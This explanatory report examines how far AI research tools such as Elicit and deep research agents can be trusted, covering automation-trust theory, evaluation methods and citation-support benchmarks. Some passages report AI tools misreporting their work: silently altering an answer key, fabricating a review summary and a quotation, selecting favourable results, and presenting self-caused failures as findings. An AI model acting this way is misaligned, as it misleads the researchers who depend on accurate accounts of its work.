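# Trustworthiness, transparency and error tolerance in AI tools for research

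## What makes a research tool trustworthy, transparent and error-tolerant?

An AI research tool is software built on a language model, a program that generates text from statistical patterns in a very large body of writing. Researchers use these tools to search the literature, extract data from papers, write cited reports and run analyses. The outputs are often useful but sometimes wrong, and a wrong output can look exactly like a right one. Three design principles address this problem. A tool should be trustworthy, meaning that it deserves to be relied on for the task at hand. It should be transparent, so that a person can check its work. The tool and the workflow around it should also be error-tolerant, so that the final result is sound even if some intermediate outputs are wrong.

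A researcher who wants to know whether a herbal supplement reduces anxiety might type the question into an AI tool and receive a report with 40 claims, each with a citation. The claims might cover the size of the effect in a trial, the usual dose or a side effect, and any of them could be wrong in different ways. The cited paper may not exist (a fabricated reference), or it may exist but not support the claim (an unsupported claim). The claim may also match its source, but the source may be a badly run trial. Checking that the paper exists and supports the claim would not reveal that problem.

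### The kinds of tool

Literature search and synthesis tools find papers and summarise them. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) watched 15 researchers think aloud while using two such commercial tools, Research Rabbit and Elicit. Research Rabbit starts from a paper the user already has and finds others through citation links and similar content. Elicit takes a question in ordinary language and summarises what a collection of papers reports.

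Elicit also does data extraction, which means collecting the same items, such as the number of participants or the dose, from every paper in a set and putting them in a table. Extraction matters most in a systematic review, a literature review that uses a documented search, fixed inclusion rules and structured data extraction.

A deep research agent, such as OpenAI's Deep Research, searches many sources over many steps and writes a report with citations. The supplement report would come from a tool like this. Other agents run whole studies. The AI Scientist, for example, reviews literature, generates hypotheses, runs computational experiments and writes the paper without a researcher's involvement.

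An agent differs from a chatbot in who picks the next action. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent when the system, not a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of the research. Each step the software takes unprompted is another point where a mistake can happen without anyone watching.

### How a tool produces a cited answer

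Most of these tools combine a language model with retrieval, a search step that supplies text for the model to work from. The software turns the question into search queries and runs them against an index of papers or the web. It ranks the passages it finds, labels the best ones and copies them into the model's input. The model then generates the answer roughly one word at a time, each word a likely continuation of the text before it. It generates citation labels the same way, and the software turns them into links. A deep research agent repeats this cycle many times, with the model generating each later query.

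The basic design is weak because the model generates the citations too, and no step compares the finished sentence with the passage it cites. The search may have missed the decisive trial. The passage may be an abstract that leaves out how many participants dropped out. Or the model may fill a gap with something from its training data and attach a nearby citation label. Readers cannot detect these problems from the fluency of the text, because the model learns fluency from well-formed prose and can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. "The trial enrolled 600 adults" reads just as smoothly if the trial enrolled 60. Gautam and colleagues found that the outputs' confident tone made it harder for participants to pick out the ones that most needed scrutiny.

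### Trust and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, people conflate trust, which is the user's attitude, with trustworthiness, which is a property of the tool. Trustworthiness depends on the task, since the same product may be excellent at finding trials but poor at reading their dosing tables.

The vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and industrial control. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behaviour. The researcher can trust the supplement report and still check it because her journal requires it, or distrust it and paste it in anyway because the deadline is tonight.

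Some later definitions require trust to be justified. Gautam and colleagues, for instance, describe trust in AI-supported research as a justified willingness to rely on the system. This makes misplaced trust hard to describe, and since misplaced trust is the main concern, the older definition is more useful.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Trust below that level is distrust, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefits. With research tools, the corresponding behaviours are over-reliance (accepting wrong outputs) and under-reliance (rejecting or redoing correct ones).

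Calibration on average is not enough. If 36 of the 40 claims are right, a researcher who believes that about nine in ten will hold up is perfectly calibrated about the report as a whole but does not know which four to reject. She lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how far the trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. With high specificity, she might accept the tool's list of trials but look up every dose. Their advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". This is commercially awkward, because an interface that marks its weak claims may well look worse in a demonstration than one that marks none.

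*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) groups trustworthiness under six requirements, including fairness, privacy, accountability, and robustness and accuracy. The last of these matters most for software that reads papers. In engineering, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) more narrowly defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted". By its criterion, a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. What is acceptable depends on the use. A wrong dose, for example, matters far more in a leaflet for patients than in notes for a seminar.

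### Transparency

Kowald and colleagues define a transparent system as one that people can understand and that comes with information explaining its decisions. Gautam and colleagues take a more practical view and ask for information in a form that supports understanding and scrutiny "rather than mere disclosure".

The supplement report might come with the name of the model, a list of 200 web pages visited and a 90-page log of steps. All of this could be accurate without helping the researcher judge whether claim 17 is right. A link from claim 17 to the exact sentence in the trial report is far shorter and might settle the matter in a minute. Such a link is a piece of provenance, the record of which source, passage or computation a statement came from. Provenance is useful because it reduces the time and skill needed to find out whether an output is right.

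*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) claims that researchers can only tell a supported answer from a misread or invented one by redoing the work. That is roughly true of text without provenance, but too pessimistic for a report with good provenance, because opening one passage takes far less work than repeating the whole search.

Developers do not yet release much of what outsiders need to check a system's work. Among 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with execution traces or with seeds (the starting numbers for random processes), either of which helps an outsider reproduce a run. Even a complete trace is not enough. In an experiment in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditing agents searched the records of other AI agents' research for errors and missed some, and the paper concludes that the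 relevant evidence must also be easy to find. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) suggests that programming tools should show by default which checks have already been done, such as a comparison of the output with known values, so that scientists need not rely on whether the output looks correct.

### Error tolerance

In January 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann gave lectures on how to build a reliable machine out of unreliable parts. The published version, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), treats error as "an essential part of the process" and designs around it. One of its constructions feeds the same input to several identical machines and takes the majority result, which helps only if the parts are good enough and their errors are sufficiently independent. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science*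 takes the same approach to language models, treating their drawbacks as properties to manage rather than defects that further training will remove.

Arithmetic supports that attitude even for very good tools. If each of the 40 claims has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67%, so about one report in three would contain a mistake.

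The computer engineers Avižienis and colleagues later defined a fault as the cause of an error, an error as a wrong state inside the system, and a failure as the service itself going wrong. In the supplement question, the fault might be a flaw in the software that parses tables, the error a wrong number in the draft, and the failure a published review that reports the wrong effect. Many errors never cause a failure, and fault tolerance aims to keep them from doing so.

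The human side of error tolerance comes from usability and cockpit design. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), an international standard confirmed in 2025, recommends that interactive systems help users avoid errors, tolerate identifiable errors and assist with recovery. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on cockpit equipment, *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), assumes that even well-trained and rested crews will make errors and that nobody has a validated method for predicting how often.

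Both documents, however, deal with the user's errors, and the ISO definition of "use error" explicitly excludes system malfunctions. With a research tool, the software usually makes the first mistake, and the researcher makes the second by failing to notice it. Error tolerance for research therefore has to borrow from both traditions in four areas: prevention, detection, containment and recovery.

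Prevention keeps wrong outputs from arising. Aircraft designers put guards over switches whose effect a pilot cannot reverse in flight. Similarly, a literature tool can leave out any reference that has no match in a bibliographic database.

Detection finds the errors that are not prevented. The FAA's example is a temporary flight plan, which the crew reviews before accepting. A researcher does the equivalent when she checks a claim against the cited passage before adding it to her manuscript.

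Containment limits how far an error spreads before anyone notices it. If one claim gives the wrong dose and the tool uses that dose to calculate an average across trials, the average will be wrong too. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), a set of lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, recommends verification at every stage for this reason. It also recommends working from the raw data rather than a model's interpretation of it, because language models tend to mistake errors for signal.

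Recovery means repairing the work once somebody knows about an error. The researcher corrects claim 17, then finds and redoes every sentence and calculation that depended on it. Without provenance, she may have to start again.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small study of how well six language models could judge an author's age, shows how research can tolerate errors from AI tools. The tools used for coding and analysis fabricated a code-review summary, silently altered an answer key and invented a quotation. Manual checks caught all three errors before release, so they did not affect the published results. The study produced a sound result with unreliable tools, though the checks may have missed other errors.

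More protection is not always better. The FAA warns that crews may bypass protections that become a nuisance in daily operation. If a tool required a separate confirmation for each of the 40 claims, the researcher would be tempted to click through all of them without checking.

### How the principles depend on each other

People can only catch errors in work they can inspect. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) describes how Luo and colleagues evaluated two open-source AI Scientist systems and found several kinds of fault, including overlap between training and test data and the selection of favourable results after the fact. These faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and the evaluators needed the logs and code to find them. The supplement report could have the same kind of hidden fault. If the agent ran eight searches and wrote up only the two that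 found a benefit, the report would be misleading even though all 40 citations might be accurate, and a reader would need a record of the searches to discover the problem.

Calibrated trust depends on knowing how reliable the tool is. A researcher who has never seen its error rate must judge it by surface features. Lee and See cite work in which a formal photograph of the author raised readers' trust in a research article and an informal one lowered it. Polished prose and neat citations are similarly weak evidence of a tool's reliability.

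Trust also affects how well people detect errors, so the principles can conflict. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks were poor at detecting its failures, even when they were highly experienced pilots. People whose only task was monitoring detected almost all of the failures, but few researchers are in that position. If the same pattern holds for research tools, a tool that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy will make fewer errors, but its users will be less likely to notice each one that remains.

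Lee and See also infer that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes serve users better than a more capable one whose workings they cannot follow. For the supplement question, that could mean choosing a database search with a visible query and a table of trials over an agent that reads 200 web pages and returns prose.

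## How can anyone show that a tool deserves trust?

Researchers can match their trust in a tool to its reliability only if someone has measured that reliability. Reliability depends on the task, so each task needs its own measurement. For instance, separate benchmarks measure whether citations support the sentences they are attached to. Reliability can also vary widely within one job, and an average can hide the differences. In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues set the same pass mark for every item they asked Elicit to extract. Elicit passed in all seven of the reviews they used when identifying whether a paper had a conflict-of-interest statement, but in only one of six when identifying who had funded the work.

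Elicit makes a good test case because its makers have explained how they check it and several outside groups have tested it.

### What Elicit's makers told users in 2022

Ought, the non-profit lab that built Elicit, published a frank account of the product in April 2022. It told users, "You are the researcher and the expert, not Elicit" (Ought, 2022), and instructed them to treat the results as a starting point, open the abstract or full text behind each row, and search for both sides of their question.

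The account also described the software step by step. Elicit retrieved titles and abstracts for the top 1,000 matches in an academic database, ranked them with two language models, and passed the top eight to other models that summarised each abstract and filled in columns such as dose or number of participants. This description helps a user see where things can go wrong. For example, a decisive trial that ranked ninth would not be summarised or have its data extracted. Ought had also renamed the column "Answer to your question" to "Takeaway from abstract", because the old name sounded too strong and hid where the answer came from.

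Ought advised users to think of Elicit's output as "around 80-90% accurate". It warned that Elicit could misinterpret what a number referred to, and that it summarised bad studies the same way as good ones. The figure was a useful warning, but Ought described no test behind it, so users could not tell which tasks or how many papers it covered, or who had judged the answers. The range is also wide, since a tool that is 80% accurate makes twice as many errors as one that is 90% accurate.

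### Using one model to grade another

The company that now makes the tool, also called Elicit, is more ambitious. It argues in *Trust at scale* that users should be able to rely on answers without double-checking each one, because a tool saves little work if a person has to check every output. The company's staff therefore have to measure accuracy themselves, and do so again whenever they change a model or a prompt (the written instructions to the model).

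Elicit's evaluators found no ordinary way to check its answers that was good enough without being slow or expensive. Checking answers against papers by hand is trustworthy but slow, and subject experts are expensive and hard to find. Hired contractors cost less but generally lacked specialist knowledge. Public test sets of questions and answers were quick to run but did not match what Elicit's customers ask.

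The company's solution is automatic evaluation, in which one language model grades another's output. The company illustrates this with a trial of ashwagandha, a medicinal herb, in ageing, overweight men. The software extracts the intervention from the paper just as it would for a customer, and gets a daily dose of 21 mg of the active compounds for eight weeks. It then sends that answer and the full paper to a second model, the evaluator, which outputs yes or no for whether the answer is accurate. The share of yes outputs over many papers is an estimate of accuracy.

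The evaluator is a language model too, so it also needs checking. Elicit does this with a "meta-eval". People score a set of answers, and staff calculate how often the evaluator agrees with them. If agreement is poor, staff rewrite the evaluator's prompt or pick another model, and compare again. Once they are satisfied, the evaluator runs with no further human scoring. Elicit says a meta-eval takes less than a day of work, but it has to be repeated whenever the evaluator changes, which is why the company was still grading extractions with older versions of GPT-4 when it wrote the post.

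Agreement with human graders can be misleading, however. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and the evaluator accepts all 900 but also accepts 50 of the 100 wrong ones. It agrees with the human graders 95% of the time but misses half of the errors, and it reports an accuracy of 95% when the true accuracy is 90%. The problem gets worse as tools improve. If 980 answers are right, an evaluator that accepts every answer reaches 98% agreement. A meta-eval should therefore report separately how many of the wrong answers the evaluator caught.

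The wording of the evaluation question also matters. An evaluator that looks only for false statements may pass an answer that gives one dose from a trial that tested two. Such omissions are common. In *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) tested language models on extracting data for meta-analyses, which statistically pool the results of many studies. Every model had high precision (most of what it extracted was right) but poor recall (it left out key information). Prompts customised to the task raised recall by up to 15%.

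Elicit's more rigorous method uses gold standards, which are correct answers that people have extracted and verified in advance. The company has hundreds of them. The evaluator only has to check whether two short answers mean the same thing, which is much easier than judging a whole paper. Staff still have to choose how strict the evaluator should be. A very strict one would mark Elicit's correct answer about ashwagandha wrong because it mentioned "two tablets of 10.5 mg" and the gold standard did not. A very lax one might accept a wrong dose. The company uses stricter prompts for numbers than for summaries.

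Elicit acknowledges that gold standards take a long time to write, do not suit tasks with many acceptable answers, and have turned out to contain mistakes. There is also evidence that models favour their own text, so the company has sometimes got more trustworthy results by using one developer's model to grade output from another's.

The post describes the method but gives no accuracy figures. An Elicit support page on invented content likewise mentions "lots of internal evaluations" but reports no results. The method is sensible, but a description of it is weak evidence that the product is reliable.

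### What outsiders found

The most detailed independent test is by Lagisz and colleagues, who work mostly in ecology and evolution. They used seven published reviews whose lead authors were on the team, so they already had data that people had extracted and checked. For each review, they developed prompts on eight papers, revising each prompt up to five times until Elicit matched the human answer on at least seven of the eight. They then ran the successful prompts on eight new papers per review.

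Of the 90 variables they tried, 70 (78%) passed during development, but only 48 of those 70 (69%) passed again on new papers. Of Elicit's individual answers on the new papers, 86.6% were right, which is within Ought's range from 2022.

People did considerably better than Elicit on the 26 variables for which two researchers had extracted the data independently. The researchers disagreed with each other on 4 of 208 values (1.9%), while Elicit disagreed with the human reference on 22 (10.6%). The team notes that a typical meta-analysis in ecology and evolution covers about 23 studies. With ten variables per study, those rates would produce about 24 discrepancies from Elicit and about 4 from a second person.

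Some of the errors followed a pattern, which helps users who know it. Elicit often treated a mention of ethics approval as evidence of a registered study protocol. It also had trouble with papers that reported several experiments. Only three of the six variables that called for a single number passed during development.

The team also tested whether Elicit gave the same output twice. With the same prompts and files but a different user account, it returned the same value in 476 of 536 cases (89%). The quotations it supplies to support each value were much less consistent. The paper's abstract reports that 46% matched, but according to the counts in its results section, 200 sets of quotations matched (37%), 248 differed (46%), and 88 had at least one quotation missing. Two different quotations can both support the same value, so a mismatch is not necessarily an error, but a colleague who repeats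 the extraction may have different evidence to check.

In May 2025 Elicit made its "high accuracy" mode the default for everyone, and the team ran the extractions again. Sixty values went from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right. Overall accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Whatever the cause, researchers who had validated their prompts in April could not assume that the results still held in June. The study's own figures may also be out of date, since they describe Elicit in the first half of 2025 and the models underneath such products have improved a great deal since.

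Results from other extraction tests varied widely. Bianchi and Vetsch (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model*, compared Elicit with a human reviewer on 20 randomised trials. According to a summary by Lagisz and colleagues, 4% of Elicit's answers deviated significantly from the reviewer's, and another 46% were broadly valid but missed important details. The same summary reports that Helms Andersen and colleagues found Elicit 91% accurate over 180 values. It was always right about study design and participants, but only 73% of the time on items specific to the review. Spillas and colleagues judged Elicit's answers on 33 fisheries papers to be about as good as a person's.

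A tool's searching needs its own test, because good extraction does not make up for a poor search. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews* uses the usual design, which is to check how many of the studies included in finished systematic reviews, here four, the tool finds. The proportion found is the search's sensitivity, also called recall. Precision is the proportion of the tool's results that belong in the review. Sensitivity matters more for a systematic review, because a person can discard an irrelevant paper but cannot notice one that never appeared. Lagisz and colleagues cite two case studies of searching and screening with Elicit, and both point to limited accuracy and repeatability.

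### Why the figures differ

A developer's test and an outsider's test of the same product can disagree even when both are honest. Results depend heavily on the questions testers ask. Elicit's gold standards cover many of its predefined columns, such as "Intervention" and "Region", which the company has had time to refine. Outsiders tend to bring questions from their own reviews, and the gap between 100% and 73% in the Helms Andersen test suggests how much harder those can be. Results also depend on what testers leave out. Spillas and colleagues excluded papers that did not contain the answer, so their test could not show whether Elicit would invent one. Lagisz and colleagues kept such papers but excluded scanned PDFs that Elicit could not read. They also did not ask for the numbers behind effect sizes, which papers often report only in tables or figures, so their result may overstate Elicit's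 performance too.

Reporting a tool's score on the same papers used to refine it also overstates its accuracy. A prompt with a true accuracy of 80% has about a 50% chance of getting at least seven out of eight papers right. With up to five attempts on the same eight papers, quite a few mediocre prompts will pass by luck, and some will then fail on new papers. The fall from 70 passing variables to 48 is what one would expect.

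The human reference answers also contain errors. A perfect tool would score only 98% against a reference that is 2% wrong. Lagisz and colleagues found eight human errors by checking cases where Elicit disagreed with the reference, and corrected them. That was reasonable, but this kind of correction can only raise the tool's score, because any mistake that Elicit and the human extractor both made goes unchecked and still counts as a right answer.

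Finally, testers use different grading rules. A valid but incomplete answer might count as a success in a test that checks whether the core meaning is the same, as a failure in a stricter one, and as "partially equal" in the study by Bianchi and Vetsch. Almost half of the answers in that study were "partially equal", so the choice of rule could move the reported success rate from about 50% to 96%.

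### Benchmark scores and real work

General benchmark scores are even less informative about a particular research task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong describes how Epoch tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. None of the six, including the two that top the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

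*We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), by Hong, Burnham and Bye, reports on an earlier round of the same project, held in October 2026. Each task had a list of requirements, the same ones a human employee would have to meet. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of them on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work. Some of the failures were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a text budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled a researcher who read only the write-up.

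Even on the index, the overall ranking can differ from the ranking on a component. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. The underlying benchmarks also vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, of eight benchmarks Epoch had recently reviewed, one was verified, three were flawed and four lacked enough information for a verdict.

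Epoch's test has its own selection effect. The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation, and the results might differ in a biology lab. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that models have mastered lowers the average, so the score understates how much of the work a model can do. The chart task also shows that a tool can earn trust for one job while failing at the rest.

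### What RAISE asks of tool makers

Evidence synthesis, the field that produces systematic reviews, has gone furthest in specifying what developers should show. More than 30 people from organisations in the field contributed to its guidance, Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE). The three RAISE papers give recommendations for each role, guidance on building and evaluating tools, and guidance on choosing and using them. In Flemyng (2025), Cochrane and three other bodies that publish systematic reviews state that reviewers may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review, and that developers should make sure their tools follow RAISE.

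In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair say that development teams should test tools openly, state when the AI works best, disclose its limitations and their own interests, and keep monitoring the system after release. A published evaluation should explain where the test data came from and how people labelled them, describe the tool's errors, and make data and code available. For language models, evaluators must use different papers from those used to develop the prompts, and should check whether responses are stable.

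Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, illustrate the need for separate test data with two medical students. Kai scored 95% in the final exam after seeing a leaked copy, and Ren scored 68% without one. Ren's score is the better guide to what a student knows. This kind of leak is hard to rule out with commercial language models because outsiders do not know what was in the training data, which may include the reviews that supply the reference answers, along with their published data tables.

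RAISE advises reviewers to consider rejecting a tool if nobody has published a validation in a relevant setting, if the performance claims rest only on the developer's own tests, or if the developer does not answer questions. These standards are demanding because a small company may be unable to pay for outside studies in every discipline, and an academic test can be out of date by the time it appears, as the change to Elicit's default mode showed. RAISE also lets reviewers go ahead with extra monitoring when a tool looks promising but the evidence has gaps, which is probably the case for many tools.

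RAISE does not specify how accurate a tool needs to be. Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold, and Cochrane (2025) adds that there is no consensus on how correct a review should be even when people do all the work. The 87% pass mark in the Elicit study was simply seven papers out of eight. A sensible threshold would depend on how much harm an error would do and how likely someone is to catch it later. A tool that suggests papers for a person to screen can therefore be less accurate than one that excludes papers before anyone sees them.

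### A standard disclosure for every tool

Dougherty and Kiesler (2026), in *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, make a simpler proposal that every AI tool for scholarship come with a "calibration template", a short statement of its intended use, performance evaluations and known limitations. Machine learning already has similar documents for models and datasets. The proposal's weakness is that the developer fills in the template and can choose the most favourable tests. Dougherty and Kiesler recognise that templates alone are not enough, and call for shared benchmarks that would measure, for each research task, how often a tool invents references or misjudges earlier work. They say no such benchmarks exist yet.

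A template would be more useful if each accuracy figure came with the task, the tool's version, the date, the number of papers, the grading rule and who ran the test. For Elicit, one line might read: 86.6% of values correct on 56 ecology and life-science papers, early 2025, default mode since replaced, independent team, scanned papers and effect sizes excluded. Ought's 2022 statement already covered intended use and known limitations better than many products do, but its "80-90%" accuracy figure would not have met this standard.

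## Do the cited sources support the claims?

The most important measure of accuracy for a deep research agent's report is the share of its claims that the cited sources support. A reader cannot estimate this share from the 40-claim report on the herbal supplement alone, because every claim has a citation.

### How a citation can fail

Suppose claim 17 is that 300 mg of a herb a day lowered anxiety in a trial of 60 adults. The cited paper may not exist, because the model combined plausible authors with a plausible title. The paper may exist, but the link to it may be dead. The link may work but lead to an off-topic study, such as one on how farmers grow the herb. Or it may lead to the right trial, but that trial tested 600 mg.

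Software can test a link or look up a title in seconds, and an abstract usually shows whether a paper is on a different subject. Checking whether the paper supports a claim takes much more work. The researcher has to get the full text, find the relevant passage and know enough to compare it with the claim. Unsupported claims take longer to check than supported ones, because she can stop reading once she finds support but has to go through the whole paper, including the tables, to conclude that there is none.

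A claim may also have no citation at all, and checking only the citations will not reveal it. *DREAM* (2026) scored two open-source research agents at about 5 and 1 out of 100 for citation integrity, mainly because they rarely tied claims to particular sources. One of the two had the highest score for writing quality among the three systems compared.

### How tools attach citations

Many tools have the model generate citation labels as it writes each sentence. If the software only permits labels for pages it has retrieved, the cited source is guaranteed to exist, but the sentence may not have come from it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that van Dort and Heuss traced this process inside a model and found that whether the model adds a citation is separate from where the statement came from.

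Other tools write a sentence first and then search for a source that matches it. The search can find a real source that supports the claim, but it cannot show where the claim came from. It also tends to find support even for claims that most of the literature contradicts. Saxena and colleagues compared citing during writing with citing afterwards and found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness, according to *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026).

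In a third method, the model quotes an exact passage for each claim, and ordinary software checks that the words appear in the source. This check reliably confirms that the quotation is genuine, but the quotation may not prove the claim.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often the quotations that AI models cite support their claims. They gave 14 models 222 clinical questions answerable from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told the models to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. A second language model then judged whether the quotations alone backed every point in the claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5.4 reached 75.6%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%.

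Most of the claims that were not fully supported had partial support, as when a quotation backs the drug but not the dose. When Zhang and colleagues looked for better quotations in the sections Opus 5 had read, its share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Opus 5 had usually made a claim that the guideline supported but quoted too little of the guideline to show it. Readers therefore still have to open the guideline to check these claims, which the quotations were meant to make unnecessary.

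Citations can also be lost as text passes between the parts of a tool. Many deep research agents consist of several language-model components, in which searchers summarise pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared sentences from each component with the material that component had received. They counted a mistake if the material did not support the sentence, if the sentence relied on uncited material, or if its own citations were missing or incomplete.

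Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the searcher that summarised all the results of a query together made mistakes in 62.0%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were invented content, and the rest were citation faults.

These figures are approximate, since the automatic labels matched human ones on only 76% of 50 test sentences. Even so, Hirsch and colleagues found two easy fixes. They told the orchestrator not to use uncited material and gave it raw extracts instead of the researchers' notes. Together, these changes raised the share of claims with full citation support by about 5%.

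### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC tested finished reports from 14 models. They drew 130 research questions from two public benchmarks and had each model answer them through an agent with web search. Ordinary code split the reports into sentences and paired each sentence with its citations. The software then fetched every cited page and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. A language model judged the last two.

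For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of sources were relevant, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. With GPT-5.4, 100% of links worked and 94% of sources were relevant, but only 48% of claims were supported. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims, 77%, while its successor, Opus 4.6, had 54%, so a newer model is not always safer to rely on. The three open-source models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions, and their sources supported 24% to 51% of the claims.

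The team also tested two of the models with different caps on the number of tool calls (requests to search the web or open a page). The table shows the share of claims that passed the support check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
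| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The shares of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92% at every depth, so a reader who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would not have noticed a decline.

Onweller and colleagues suspect information overload, meaning that a model is more likely to mix up its sources when it has more of them to combine. The contrast in AI-Q between one document and many fits that explanation. Agents may also cite pages they have hardly read. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a much smaller model and found that sources supported 58% of its cited claims when it saw more of each source, up from 45%. If that holds for large models, an agent that reads ten papers properly may be more useful to a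 researcher than one that skims 200.

### How strict was the test?

Several scoring rules probably made support look worse than it was. The judge gave a zero if the page contradicted the claim, if it lacked the facts, or if the judge was uncertain, so an ambiguous sentence scored the same as a wrong dose.

The code also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If a paragraph had three sentences of background followed by a cited trial result, the code tested all four against the trial report, and the background could fail. Many writers cite this way, and a reader would not necessarily expect the trial report to cover the background.

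The code also scored each citation separately. If a sentence compares two trials and cites both, neither paper alone supports the whole sentence, so both citations could fail. Deeper searches probably produce more such sentences, which might explain part of the fall in the table.

The relevance judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of each web page, roughly the first two pages of a paper. Onweller and colleagues do not say whether the same limit applied to the support check. If it did, many claims taken from results sections would have failed automatically. The team reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand but does not report how often it agreed with them.

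Each model also seems to have answered about 30 questions, not 130, since every success rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth (83.3%, 96.7% and so on). The depth experiment has no reported sample sizes, and GPT-5.4's score fell unevenly, by 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 between 100 and 150. Claude's decline was smoother and nearly over by 50 calls. The direction is credible in both cases, but the 17% figure needs replication before anyone relies on it.

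### Why other tests give higher figures

In an earlier benchmark, the cited sources supported the claims much more often. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected reports on 100 expert-written tasks in April and May 2025. Citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research, 81% for Gemini's, 84% for Grok's and 90% for Perplexity's. Chatbots with a search tool ranged more widely, from 39% for one Perplexity model to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

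Agents are unlikely to have become so much worse in a year, and the topics cannot explain much of the gap, because Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from this same benchmark. The differences in scoring matter more. Du and colleagues had a language model extract each statement together with the link cited for it, so background sentences were less likely to be checked against a source that wasn't meant to support them. They also merged statements that repeated the same fact from the same page. Their judge assessed whether the page gave sufficient evidence, with no separate rule that uncertainty meant failure. The tools differed too. Du and colleagues tested finished commercial products, while Onweller and colleagues put models into their own agent and instructed it to search to a minimum depth.

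Du and colleagues also compared their judge with people on 100 pairs of statements and links. Its verdicts matched theirs on 96% of the pairs that people considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported. Errors of that size would lower a true score of about 80% to a measured 78%, so they cannot explain the gap either.

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, gives citation quality scores of 42% to 65%, which fall within the range that Onweller and colleagues found for frontier models, but it measures something different. For each of 100 tasks, experts wrote a list of criteria, about five of them on citations, and a language model judged whether the report met them. Most of the citation criteria require the report to cite the primary documents that an expert would expect. A report could therefore score badly for citing good newspaper coverage of a company's accounts instead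 of the accounts themselves, even if the coverage supported every claim.

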